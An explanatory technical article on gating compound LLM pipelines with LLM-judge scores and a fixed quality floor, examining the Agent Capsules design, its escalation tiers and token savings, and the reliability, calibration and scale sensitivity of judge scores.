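# Using LLM judge scores and a fixed quality floor to gate compound AI pipelines

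## Compound pipelines, LLM judges and quality gates

A quality gate holds software back until its measured quality meets a set standard. Developers now use such gates in systems that make several calls to a large language model (LLM). A second language model, called an LLM judge, can provide the measurement by scoring outputs on a scale such as 0 to 1. One purpose of these gates is to save money without losing quality. The system may use a cheaper method only while the average score of recent outputs stays above a fixed floor, such as 0.75.

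*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) starts with the example of a five-agent due diligence pipeline that runs a thousand times a day. Due diligence is the research that a buyer or investor does on a company before committing money. The pipeline uses separate LLM calls to research the company, analyse the findings and write them up. Five calls per run make at least 5,000 calls a day, and each call adds the cost of reading its instructions and background material again. Merging the five calls into one would leave 1,000 calls a day and remove most of the repeated cost.

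The merged call may also produce a worse report. Agents that relied on tools such as web search lose access to them, and smaller models tend to compress the five sets of instructions into a single shallow answer. Ordinary software monitoring would miss these problems because it checks for crashes and timeouts, and neither problem triggers an error message. A research step without web search may still produce fluent paragraphs about the company.

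### Two meanings of "compound"

Ray uses "agent" to mean the smallest unit of work, which has a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, and produces one output per run. A pipeline is a fixed arrangement of several agents that together produce one result, in this case the due diligence report.

Pipelines are one kind of compound AI system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) introduced that term for any system that handles a task through several interacting components, such as multiple model calls, document search or external tools. One of its examples is Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and then filtered them. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) represents such a system as f(L, C, D), where L stands for the language models, C for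 the other components and D for the design that connects them. Merging calls changes D. This can make the output worse even if the model stays the same, so testing the model alone would not show whether the merge is safe.

Ray uses "compound" more narrowly, for a way of running a pipeline. In fine mode, each agent gets its own dispatch. In compound mode, a group of agents shares fewer calls or, in the most cautious variant, runs one after another, with each agent reading what the earlier ones wrote. A compound AI system can therefore run in fine mode, as the due diligence pipeline does by default.

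### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that asks for an evaluation. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, express it as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the output or outputs being evaluated. C is the context, which consists of the task, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. P is the language model, and R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written explanation.

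*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple template for such a prompt. The model receives the role of an expert evaluator, a question and a response, and must write out its reasoning before giving an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A program can extract the integer and rescale it, so that 8 out of 10 becomes 0.8. Ray's judge scores factual completeness, reasoning depth and coherence directly on a 0 to 1 scale. In both cases the judge generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in the procedure ties 0.8 to a particular share of correct facts.

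In pointwise judging, the model gives a single output an absolute score. In pairwise judging, it sees two outputs and picks the better one, which is often a better way to tell similar outputs apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the same judge evaluate 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. When the judge scored responses separately, it gave both the same number in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Direct comparison also achieved 61.2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, against 21.1% for separate scores, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures.

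Pairwise comparison is also vulnerable to judge bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features the judge favored could flip pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

A fixed floor, though, needs pointwise scores, because a rule such as "at least 0.75" requires a number for each output on its own. A pairwise judgment such as "Report A is better than report B" only ranks the reports, and both may be too poor to use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) likewise ties pointwise scoring to tasks that need calibrated absolute judgments, such as grading against a rubric.

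A developer could instead require the merged pipeline to win or tie against fine mode often enough. This would be a sensible gate on a sample of runs, but each comparison needs a fresh fine-mode output, so checking every run would mean making the calls that the merge was supposed to save.

### Why developers use judges at all

A judge is unnecessary when an exact answer exists. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends ordinary code for such checks because it is fast, cheap and reproducible. For example, a program can compare a company's stated third-quarter revenue with the true figure. The guide lists due diligence for an acquisition among the tasks where such checks don't work. Two good reports on the same company might have almost no sentences in common. Whether a report is comprehensive depends on its purpose, experts may disagree about it, and the underlying facts keep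 changing.

Human reviewers can handle that kind of variety, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of two or more deliverables. At that pace, reviewing a thousand due diligence reports a day would take more than a thousand expert hours. Specialists can also be expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

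Judge calls cost far less than human review. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares the two on a small task, checking whether the material supports a model's written rationale. Three crowd workers spending a minute each would cost about $0.60 per rationale, while the judge cost $0.017 and took two seconds. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives a similar price, about $0.014 for a judge call that reads some 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 400. A thousand such calls a day would cost $14. A long due diligence report would cost more to judge, but still far less than having people review it.

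There is some evidence that LLM judges give useful verdicts. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. However, that grader was trained for pairwise comparison, so the result does not directly support an absolute score of 0.75.

### From a score to a gate

A judge score is the number the judge returns for one output. The floor is the fixed minimum for a score or an average of scores. Because individual scores vary, a gate may use a rolling mean, which is the average score over the most recent runs. The window is the number of runs in that average.

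Suppose that the window is ten and that the merged due diligence pipeline has just received these scores:

0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.84, 0.79, 0.81, 0.77, 0.80, 0.60, 0.79

The ten scores add up to 7.80, so the rolling mean is 0.78. With a floor of 0.75, the pipeline passes even though one report scored only 0.60. If the next report scores 0.50, it replaces the oldest score (0.82) in the window, and the sum falls to 7.48 and the mean to 0.748, just under the floor. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is about 0.06 for the original ten scores and would be only 0.02 without the 0.60.

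A gate is the rule that turns such numbers into an action. In the example, the rule is "return to fine mode if the rolling mean is below 0.75". Returning to fine mode is the fallback, which is what the system does when the numbers don't pass the gate. Other fallbacks include blocking an answer or passing it to a person. The rule in the example does not check whether fine mode itself meets the quality floor, so returning to it may not raise quality enough.

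The rule for when to follow a judge matters as well as the judge itself. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) gave a judge several candidate answers to each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different documents. Always using the judge's choice produced 47 exactly right answers, one more than a simple majority vote. The researchers then let the judge overrule the majority only if its choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the majority's answer did not. With the same judge and candidates, this rule produced 52 right answers. The difference is modest, and the limit on the judge does not explain all of it, because the rule could also bring in a repaired answer from a separate check. Still, it seems right to evaluate the judge and the rule together, since a mediocre judge can do a lot of harm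 if it overrides good answers but does little if it only breaks ties.

### Three places for a gate

Gates can act at different moments, and a low score has different consequences in each.

Before a new version of the system reaches users, it must pass the gate, which runs it on a set of test cases. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* suggests generating five to ten outputs for every test input, because the same input can produce different results. A judge then labels each output as a pass or a fail and gives a reason. Eight passes out of ten give a "stability rate" of 80%, and the team sets the rate a feature must reach to be ready for production.

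A release gate can also have three outcomes. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one that promotes a build, holds it for human review or rejects it. Over 38 test runs, it marked two builds for rejection. The gate relied mainly on measurements from logs and fixed rules and used an LLM judge only as a cross-check, so it is a better example of a decision rule than of judge scoring.

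A gate **on each live response** stands between the system and the user. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documents such a gate in a program that routes requests to models from different providers. A judge scores each response from 0 to 100 against weighted criteria, and the program either blocks a response below the threshold or delivers it and records the verdict. Scores are not averaged across responses, so a single low score is enough to block a response. Every response requires an extra judge call. If that call fails, the program logs a warning and delivers the response anyway, so a delivered response has not necessarily received a passing score.

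Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a similar check that covers only the final response, not the intermediate steps. In a pipeline, such a check would catch a failed research step only if the failure was visible in the finished report.

Agent Capsules, the software that Ray presents, uses a quality gate to choose between execution modes while the system keeps serving users. It starts with shadow evaluation, which runs and scores compound mode without yet relying on the output. If the score clears the floor, the pipeline may switch to compound mode. By default, the gate then tracks the rolling mean score of the last ten runs and can return the pipeline to fine mode when the mean drops below 0.75. This protects later runs more than the current one, because a shallow report lowers the mean only after the system has delivered it.

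Keeping the pipeline with a rolling mean of 0.78 in compound mode because of that score requires four assumptions. The judge's score must track quality, so that a report with missing facts scores lower than a complete one even when both read well. The floor must match the quality buyers need. If they need reports that the judge would rate at 0.85, a mean above 0.75 doesn't show that the reports are good enough. The average must reflect current quality, although some of the ten scores may predate a change in the model or in the companies under review. Finally, when the average passes, every report must be safe to use, including the one that scored 0.60.

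## How the Agent Capsules gate works

Agent Capsules divides a pipeline into groups of agents and decides separately how to run each group. In the due diligence pipeline, two research agents with tools form one group, two analysis agents without tools form another, and a single agent does the final synthesis. Research can therefore stay in fine mode while analysis runs in compound mode.

Every group starts in fine mode and must pass two checks to leave it. A third check follows each compound run. Only the second and third checks assess quality.

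### The composition score

The first check asks whether there is enough overhead to make merging worth a try. While a group runs in fine mode, the system computes a composition score:

s = 0.45 × r + 0.25 × min(n/4, 1) + 0.25 × min(t/3, 1) − 0.05 × min(d/max(n − 1, 1), 1)

Here r is the ratio of coordination tokens to all output tokens, n is the number of agents, t is the average number of tool calls per agent, and d is the length of the longest chain of dependent agents. The balanced preset, one of several, requires a score of at least 0.23.

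For example, if one of two agents depends on the other (n = 2, d = 1), with r = 0.08 and two tool calls each, the score is 0.036 + 0.125 + 0.167 − 0.05 = 0.278, which passes. With one tool call each, the score would be 0.194, and the group would stay in fine mode.

The models Ray tested also differed in their tool use. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one tool call per agent and averaged 0.177, 0.181 and 0.208 over five runs. Two Anthropic models made at least twice as many calls and scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.245, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.264 to 0.299.

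A high composition score does not mean that merging is safe. Tool calls raise the score, even though merging can destroy tool use. Haiku had the highest score but failed the quality floor in every compound mode. When Ray ran GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest score, in the most cautious compound mode, it passed in all three groups. Under the balanced preset, the system would never have tried that mode with GPT-4o-mini.

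### The shadow evaluation and the rolling mean

If the composition score passes, the system runs the shadow evaluation. A judge score below the floor of 0.75 blocks the switch.

After the switch, the basic rule is to revert to fine mode if the rolling mean falls below the same floor. Ray gives the ten-run window only for the balanced preset, so other presets may use a different one. After reverting, the system discards its composition scores and collects new observations in fine mode before it tries again.

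The gate depends on the evaluator, the component that calls the judge. The evaluator is off by default, so the gate is inactive and there are no scores to compare with the 0.75 floor in the settings.

### Lost tools

Ray designed the gate to catch two failures. The first is that agents can stop using tools when they are merged into one call. Haiku's research agents made 2.0 to 2.5 tool calls each in fine mode but none in a merged call. Ray attributes this to the markers that separate the agents' instructions in the merged prompt, which seem to lead Haiku to write a summary immediately. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept making as many tool calls as in fine mode.

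The layout of a prompt could plausibly have such an effect. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. In one example, a small model had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. It called the counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms without the tool and got the answer wrong.

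Tool use can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the model's choices. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six open-weight models on business research tasks, with five rounds per condition. All six called tools in every session until the researchers also required the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Tool calls then fell to zero. In the software they traced, a filter caused this by blocking any token that cannot be part of valid JSON, including the opening character of a tool call. Setting tool use to "required" did not help. One model filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results".

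A judge given only the finished report might accept a more convincing fabrication. Counting tool calls would reveal the problem with almost no extra compute, so running that check alongside the judge seems wise. Ray computes the ratio of tool calls in compound mode to those in fine mode, which was 0 for Haiku, but uses it to explain the gate's decisions, which are based on the judge's score.

### Compressed answers

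The second failure is compression, which mainly affects the later agents' sections of a merged reply.

Models perform worse when a single call contains too many items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) found that performance declined slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Ray's groups contain at most four agents, though, so this effect probably does not explain their losses.

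Merging can also work well. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, combined three or four agents without tools into a single GPT-4o-mini call. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Token use fell by an average of 54% across three benchmarks. Both versions scored 100% on the third benchmark, a coding test that checked only whether the code had valid syntax.

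In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), putting 15 questions in one prompt cut the reasoning tokens of two models and raised their average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%.

These tasks mostly have short answers that a program can check. A model can shorten its working and still give the right number, whereas a due diligence report loses value when its analysis shrinks to a paragraph. A merge that works on a benchmark may therefore not work on long reports.

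### Three tiers of compound mode

Compound mode has three tiers, which save less as they come closer to fine mode.

**Standard** puts all the agents' instructions into one merged call. It saved 35% to 87% of tokens, depending on the model, but is exposed to both failures.

**Two-phase** separates tool use from writing. Each agent first makes its own tool calls and summarises what it found, then one merged call does the reasoning for the whole group. The extra calls reduce the savings to between 16% and 72%. On Haiku's research group, two-phase raised the judge score from 0.525 to 0.708, still below the floor. Li and colleagues fixed their JSON problem in a similar way, by letting the model use its tools first and imposing the format in a second call. This restored tool use to 100% of sessions.

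Ray concludes from the Haiku result that tool loss was the main failure for that model, but another of Ray's tests makes this less certain. Adding a length budget for each agent to the standard merged prompt raised Haiku's research score from 0.500 to 0.709 over seven runs, about as much as two-phase did. Unless the budget also restored the tool calls, longer sections raised the judge's score about as much as real research did. The same budget raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score from 0.483 to 0.887 and made no detectable difference to Sonnet's. It is now on by default.

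**Sequential** gives each agent its own call again, so agents do not have to share the space in one reply. It also adds what earlier agents wrote, though by default an agent now receives only the output of the agent immediately before it. This tier saves only 0% to 8% of tokens, because the repeated context offsets most of its other savings.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested a similar method, in which one model played each agent in turn within a single conversation. The method roughly matched separate agents in most cases over three runs per benchmark with GPT-4o-mini. The clearest loss was on HotpotQA, where one workflow fell from 72.1 to 68.4 on a 100-point scale. That workflow's estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53, assuming the provider could reuse all its earlier computation on the conversation. With a small open model on a coding benchmark, average input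 rose from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens, while response time barely changed. A sequential tier might therefore save money through caching even when it saves few tokens.

Ray also tried to avoid the sequential tier by improving two-phase, having agents without tools write out their full analysis before the merged call. Sonnet's analysis score rose from 0.683 to as much as 0.767, but its research score fell from 0.742 to 0.675. Sequential execution cleared the floor in both groups, scoring 0.775 to 0.783 on analysis and 0.758 to 0.833 on research.

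Ray argues that extra context gives a merged call more material to compress, so merging itself is the bottleneck. The result is a good reason to prefer sequential execution for Sonnet. It is weaker evidence for a general claim, because it comes from one model and the length budget greatly improved merged calls on two others.

### Escalate or revert

In compound mode, groups that use tools start at two-phase, and groups without tools start at standard. A group that has used a lot of tokens on coordination may start at sequential.

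When quality drops, the system can either revert the group to fine mode or keep it in compound mode and escalate to the next tier. Escalation is on by default and triggers after two consecutive readings of the rolling mean below the floor. After five consecutive readings above the floor, the group steps back one tier to save more tokens.

The two responses overlap because, under the basic rule, the system returns to fine mode as soon as the mean falls below the floor. The example below assumes that escalation takes priority and that the system reverts to fine mode only if sequential also fails. It also assumes that the mean covers all available compound scores until there are ten, and that old scores stay in the window when the tier changes.

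The invented group consists of the two research agents whose composition score was 0.278.

| Run | Mode | Judge score | Rolling mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | none | none | Keep observing |
| 2 | Fine, with two-phase in shadow | 0.79 (shadow) | none | Both checks pass, so switch to two-phase |
| 3 | Two-phase | 0.78 | 0.780 | Stay |
| 4 | Two-phase | 0.70 | 0.740 | First low reading, stay |
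| 5 | Two-phase | 0.71 | 0.730 | Second low reading, escalate |
| 6 | Sequential | 0.84 | 0.758 | First good reading, stay |
| 7 | Sequential | 0.82 | 0.770 | Stay |
| 8 | Sequential | 0.80 | 0.775 | Stay |
| 9 | Sequential | 0.83 | 0.783 | Stay |
| 10 | Sequential | 0.81 | 0.786 | Fifth good reading, step back to two-phase |

The triggers count readings of the mean, so a run can score well and still produce a low reading. If run 6 had scored 0.80, the mean would have been 0.748, and the system would have recorded a failure for sequential because of earlier scores from two-phase.

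The reverse can happen after run 10. Suppose two-phase then scores 0.70 five times in a row. The high sequential scores are still in the window, so the mean is 0.760 after run 15 and all five readings count as good. The rule would then move the group down again, to standard, if the system allows a group to go below its starting tier. If the system cleared the window at every tier change, two runs at 0.70 would be enough to escalate. Developers who adopt this design should therefore check what happens to old scores when the tier changes.

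### Quality by model and mode

Ray measured how well each model did in compound mode on the due diligence pipeline. "Auto" in the table means the system chose the tier.

| Model | Mode | Research | Analysis | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Auto | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sequential | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Auto | 0.608 | 0.733 | 0.842 |
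| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.742 |
| Haiku | Any | 0.717 | 0.608 | 0.742 |
| Sonnet | Auto or standard | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.833 |
| Sonnet | Sequential | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.833 |

Ray reports 7 to 15 runs per cell for the main tests on Sonnet and Haiku, but the table gives no run counts or margins of error. Rows for models from different companies are not comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 judged the Anthropic models and GPT-4o, which gives more generous scores, judged the rest.

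Ten of the 21 scores reach 0.75, but only one of them, Sonnet's research score of 0.775, may come from a call that merged several agents' work. Six of the others come from the two sequential rows. The remaining three come from the synthesis group under auto or standard, and that group has only one agent, so there was nothing to merge. The scores therefore support merged calls much less than the count of ten suggests.

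The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.608 for research in this table but 0.887, above the floor, in the length budget test.

### The code-review test

The main test of escalation used a code-review pipeline whose reviewing agents each make about eight tool calls in fine mode. Ray ran Sonnet under the aggressive preset seven times with escalation and seven times without.

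| | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean judge score | 0.313 | 0.724 |
| Standard deviation | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Tokens | 189,632 | 170,734 |
| Runs in compound mode | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The gain of 0.411 is about 14 times the smallest difference that Ray considers detectable with this judge. The final score is still 0.026 below the floor. Ray calls the two indistinguishable, which is fair as a statement about measurement error, but it doesn't show that the group passed.

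The run counts make it harder to say what caused the gain. Without escalation, the group ran in compound mode in only one of seven runs and in fine mode in the other six. If 0.313 is the average of all seven, merging cannot account for most of the low score. Ray estimates that restored tool access contributed about 0.18 and a more stable controller the rest. The 0.18 matches the gain from Haiku's research group in the other pipeline, so it isn't a separate measurement for Sonnet. The test is encouraging for escalation as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each part helps.

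### Token savings with and without the gate

A group saves tokens only if the gate lets it stay in compound mode. Haiku could save 53% to 75% of its tokens under automatic tier selection, but it falls below the quality floor everywhere, so it actually saves none.

The potential saving is 15% to 30% for GPT-4o-mini and 13% to 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Ray counts only the 30% and 33% savings, both in the synthesis group, as realised. It is doubtful that these two savings came from merging, because the synthesis group has one agent and Agent Capsules disables compound mode for groups with fewer than two.

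Sonnet could save 43% to 48% under automatic selection. Its largest reported saving, 85.5%, comes from sequential execution with an instruction to be concise and aim for 300 to 400 words. That saving is measured against sequential execution without the instruction, which saves at most 8% compared with fine mode. Most of the reduction therefore comes from shorter answers, and a developer could try the same instruction in fine mode.

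The instruction did not measurably change quality for Sonnet or Haiku over seven runs, but Gemini's score fell by 0.160. Ray therefore changed the system to add it only when a group's agents average more than 1,500 output tokens each. This cut Sonnet's output tokens by 63% on the due diligence pipeline. The test bypassed the evaluator, so there is no quality score for those runs.

Sequential mode can even use more tokens than fine mode. In a later comparison with the DSPy framework, Sonnet used 40,711 tokens per task in sequential mode, 17% more than the 34,753 it used in fine mode. Sequential mode scored higher, so the extra tokens may have been worth it, but the gate would have preserved quality without saving any tokens.

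*Learning What to Skip* (2026) reduces token cost by skipping steps that a workflow seems not to need, instead of merging steps, and counts the individual tasks that get worse as a result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this cut token cost by 8.6% and left average accuracy unchanged at 73.0%, although one task got worse.

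## What a judge score between 0 and 1 measures

Ray's judge combines several qualities in one number, so a thorough report with shallow analysis and a deep one with gaps could both score 0.8. The score is not the share of facts that are correct. It is also not the probability that a report is acceptable, unless people have checked many reports scored 0.8 and accepted about 80% of them, and found a similar match at other scores.

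A judge score is like a reading from an uncalibrated instrument. Changing the judge's model version, prompt, numeric range or sampling settings can change the score for the same report.

### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same output the same score each time, and valid if its scores track real quality. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, gives the extreme case of a judge that passes every response. Its scores are perfectly repeatable but carry no information about quality.

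It is often easy to get repeatable scores from a judge. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 94% of the answers got the same score every time. Two different judges in that study agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

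Judges do not always give the same result when a case is repeated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and even the most consistent one gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation of repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01, on a scale wider than 0 to 1. The average scores still ranked the answers about equally well, which is good enough for choosing the better of two systems, but a fixed floor requires the scores themselves to be stable.

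A judge can give consistent scores that are badly wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to physics questions at several temperatures. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to its average error. The error was about 0.11 when the judge had a correct solution to compare with, 0.19 when it had none and 0.36 when the researchers gave it a false one. For two human markers, it was 0.051. Scoring the same answers again would not have revealed that the solution was false.

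In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times. All of them reached a standard level of repeatability with one or two readings per essay, and their correlations with human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56. Yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, so a fixed pass mark would be harder to reach with one than with the other. Correlation doesn't reflect such differences because adding 200 points to every score leaves it unchanged.

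A judge's harshness affects which essays pass a fixed cut-off. At a cut-off of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on one harsh judge's scores. Averaging more readings from this judge would make its scores steadier but no less harsh.

A judge can also give repeatable results and still be biased, for example by always favoring the answer it reads first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that judges that were highly consistent over repeated runs often strongly preferred answers in a particular position.

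### How the numeric range changes the score

Scores of 4 out of 5, 80 out of 100 and 0.8 may not be equivalent when they come from an LLM judge, because the numeric range can affect the score. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numeric ranges, with the same criteria, and converted the results to a common scale of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the 0 to 5 range and 94.9 on the 0 to 1 range.

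Individual scores moved much more than the averages. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, 28.1% of answers moved by more than 10 points out of 100 between these two ranges, and 15.2% moved by more than 20. On a 0 to 1 scale, a 10-point drop can take a report from 0.80, above the floor, to 0.70, below it.

Part of the reason seems to be that judges favor certain numbers. On the 0 to 5 range, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Nobody would choose that range in practice, but the result shows that the judge did not fully adjust its scoring to the limits in the prompt.

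In Ray's results, Haiku's research group scored an average of 0.500 over seven runs in the standard merged mode, with a standard deviation of 0.000. The judge may have defaulted to a round number, since seven separately written reports are unlikely to be equally good to three decimal places.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On mathematics problems with the 6.2 to 7.2 range, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. It helped much less on Arena-Hard, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. A due diligence report is more like an Arena-Hard answer than a mathematics problem, so the instruction is worth adding but probably won't be enough.

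Stronger judges generally gave more stable scores. When the researchers changed the scoring range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

Finer scales do not reliably give more information. *PersistBench* (2026) had three judges score 30 samples, and all three gave the same score in 40% of cases on a 5-point scale but only 6.7% on a 9-point scale. Some of that drop is expected, since more options leave more room to disagree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that a 5-point scale improved reliability modestly and that a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges with twelve human raters and found the best agreement on a 0 to 5 scale.

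A floor of 0.75 may therefore look more precise than the judge's scores are. If a judge scores only in multiples of 0.1, a floor of 0.75 on single scores has the same effect as a floor of 0.8.

Judges may also compress the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when the human rating of an essay rose by one level, judges' ratings rose by only 0.14 to 0.54 levels, depending on the trait. If a judge's scores move half as far as quality does, a fall in the mean score from 0.80 to 0.75 would reflect a 0.10 fall in quality. However, in Sunkavalli's more careful check on four sets of English essays, two sets showed compression, one showed none and one showed the opposite.

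### Yes-or-no criteria

A developer can replace the single score with a list of yes-or-no criteria and report the share that the output meets. If the due diligence report is checked against twelve criteria, such as "states revenue for the last three years" or "names the main competitors", and meets nine, it scores 0.75. Unlike the single score, this number is a share, though only of the criteria on the list.

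LLM judges agree more closely with people on yes-or-no questions than on questions that allow partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) evaluated long reports written by research agents, a task close to due diligence. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between judges and humans was 0.53 to 0.57 when the judge could give partial credit and 0.72 to 0.76 when it could only answer yes or no. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, nine LLM judgments were unanimous on 85.79% of yes-or-no decisions. A single judgment matched a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two humans matched each other (89.6%).

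Small judges can fail even at yes-or-no questions. Dussert gave four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters 49 regulatory compliance cases, each with four such questions. Their answers matched the expected ones only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. The models tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, and sometimes marked a response as compliant after describing a violation in their reasoning. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

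For a merged pipeline, a checklist seems a better basis for a floor than one overall impression, provided the judge is a strong model. It would also show which criterion a merge had damaged. But someone has to write the criteria, and a list can easily leave out depth of analysis, which merged calls tend to lose.

### The smallest difference a judge can detect

To measure repeatability, Ray had each judge score three prepared pairs of outputs, ranging from low to high quality, seven times each. The standard deviation averaged 0.012 for Claude Opus and 0.032 for GPT-4o. Ray then set a minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two scores that should count as real, at 0.030 for Opus and 0.065 for GPT-4o. These limits are about 2.5 and 2 times the standard deviations, but they don't come from a formula.

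This noise matters most near the floor. Suppose repeated readings of one report average 0.77 and follow a normal distribution. A single GPT-4o reading would fall below 0.75 about 27% of the time, and a single Opus reading about 5% of the time. One unlucky reading could therefore cause the shadow evaluation to block a switch to compound mode.

The limits also apply to Ray's own comparisons. One tests Agent Capsules against a hand-built version of a 14-agent pipeline in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In fine mode, Agent Capsules scored 0.827 and LangGraph 0.807, a gain of 0.020. Ray writes that this exceeds the Opus limit of 0.030, which is an error. The comparison used 15 runs per cell instead of seven, which could justify a lower limit. If the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, it would be about 0.0205, still slightly more than the gain. In compound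 mode, the gain was only 0.017. The test therefore found no detectable difference in quality, though the 51% saving in input tokens does not depend on the judge.

Even 0.030 is probably too low a limit for comparing pipelines. The repeatability test rescored fixed texts, so it measured only the judge's noise. A pipeline writes a new report on every run, and differences between those reports add further variation to the scores.

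Ray's test of prompt caching shows how much this can matter. The change rearranged prompts so that the provider could reuse earlier computation, and by Ray's account the model still received the same content in the same order. Quality should have stayed the same, but the average score rose from 0.839 to 0.883 on the due diligence pipeline and from 0.873 to 0.934 on code review. Ray counts both increases as real improvements because they exceed 0.030.

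The due diligence scores had standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.066 over seven runs, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.026. The gain of 0.044 is only 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The code review gain is clearer, at 2.8 standard errors, and moving text into the system prompt may have had some real effect. Still, it seems wise to compare a difference with the spread of scores over whole pipeline runs, not just with the judge's repeatability.

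*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reached a similar conclusion about its own judge. Even after GPT-4o mini scored each sampled answer ten times, the uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. The paper advises reading its ranking as broad tiers.

### One report, two judges

Two judges can each give repeatable scores without sharing a scale. On a nearly identical pair of outputs, Opus gave 0.725 and GPT-4o about 0.90, a gap that Ray puts at about 0.17. The floor is still 0.75 for both judges.

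GPT-4o-mini in sequential mode passed the floor in all three groups of the due diligence pipeline, with GPT-4o as the judge. Subtracting 0.17 gives a rough idea of what Opus might have said:

| Group | GPT-4o's score | Score minus 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.883 | 0.713 |
| Analysis | 0.808 | 0.638 |
| Synthesis | 0.833 | 0.663 |

All three groups would fail, so the gate would return the pipeline to fine mode or keep it there, even though the reports had not changed.

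This is an illustration and not an estimate of Opus's scores, because the gap comes from one pair of outputs and cannot be the same everywhere. Opus gave Sonnet's sequential research 0.833, and adding 0.17 would give a GPT-4o score of 1.003, which is off the scale. The gap must shrink near the top, and it may grow or shrink elsewhere. (Whether a judge favors models from its own family is a separate problem.)

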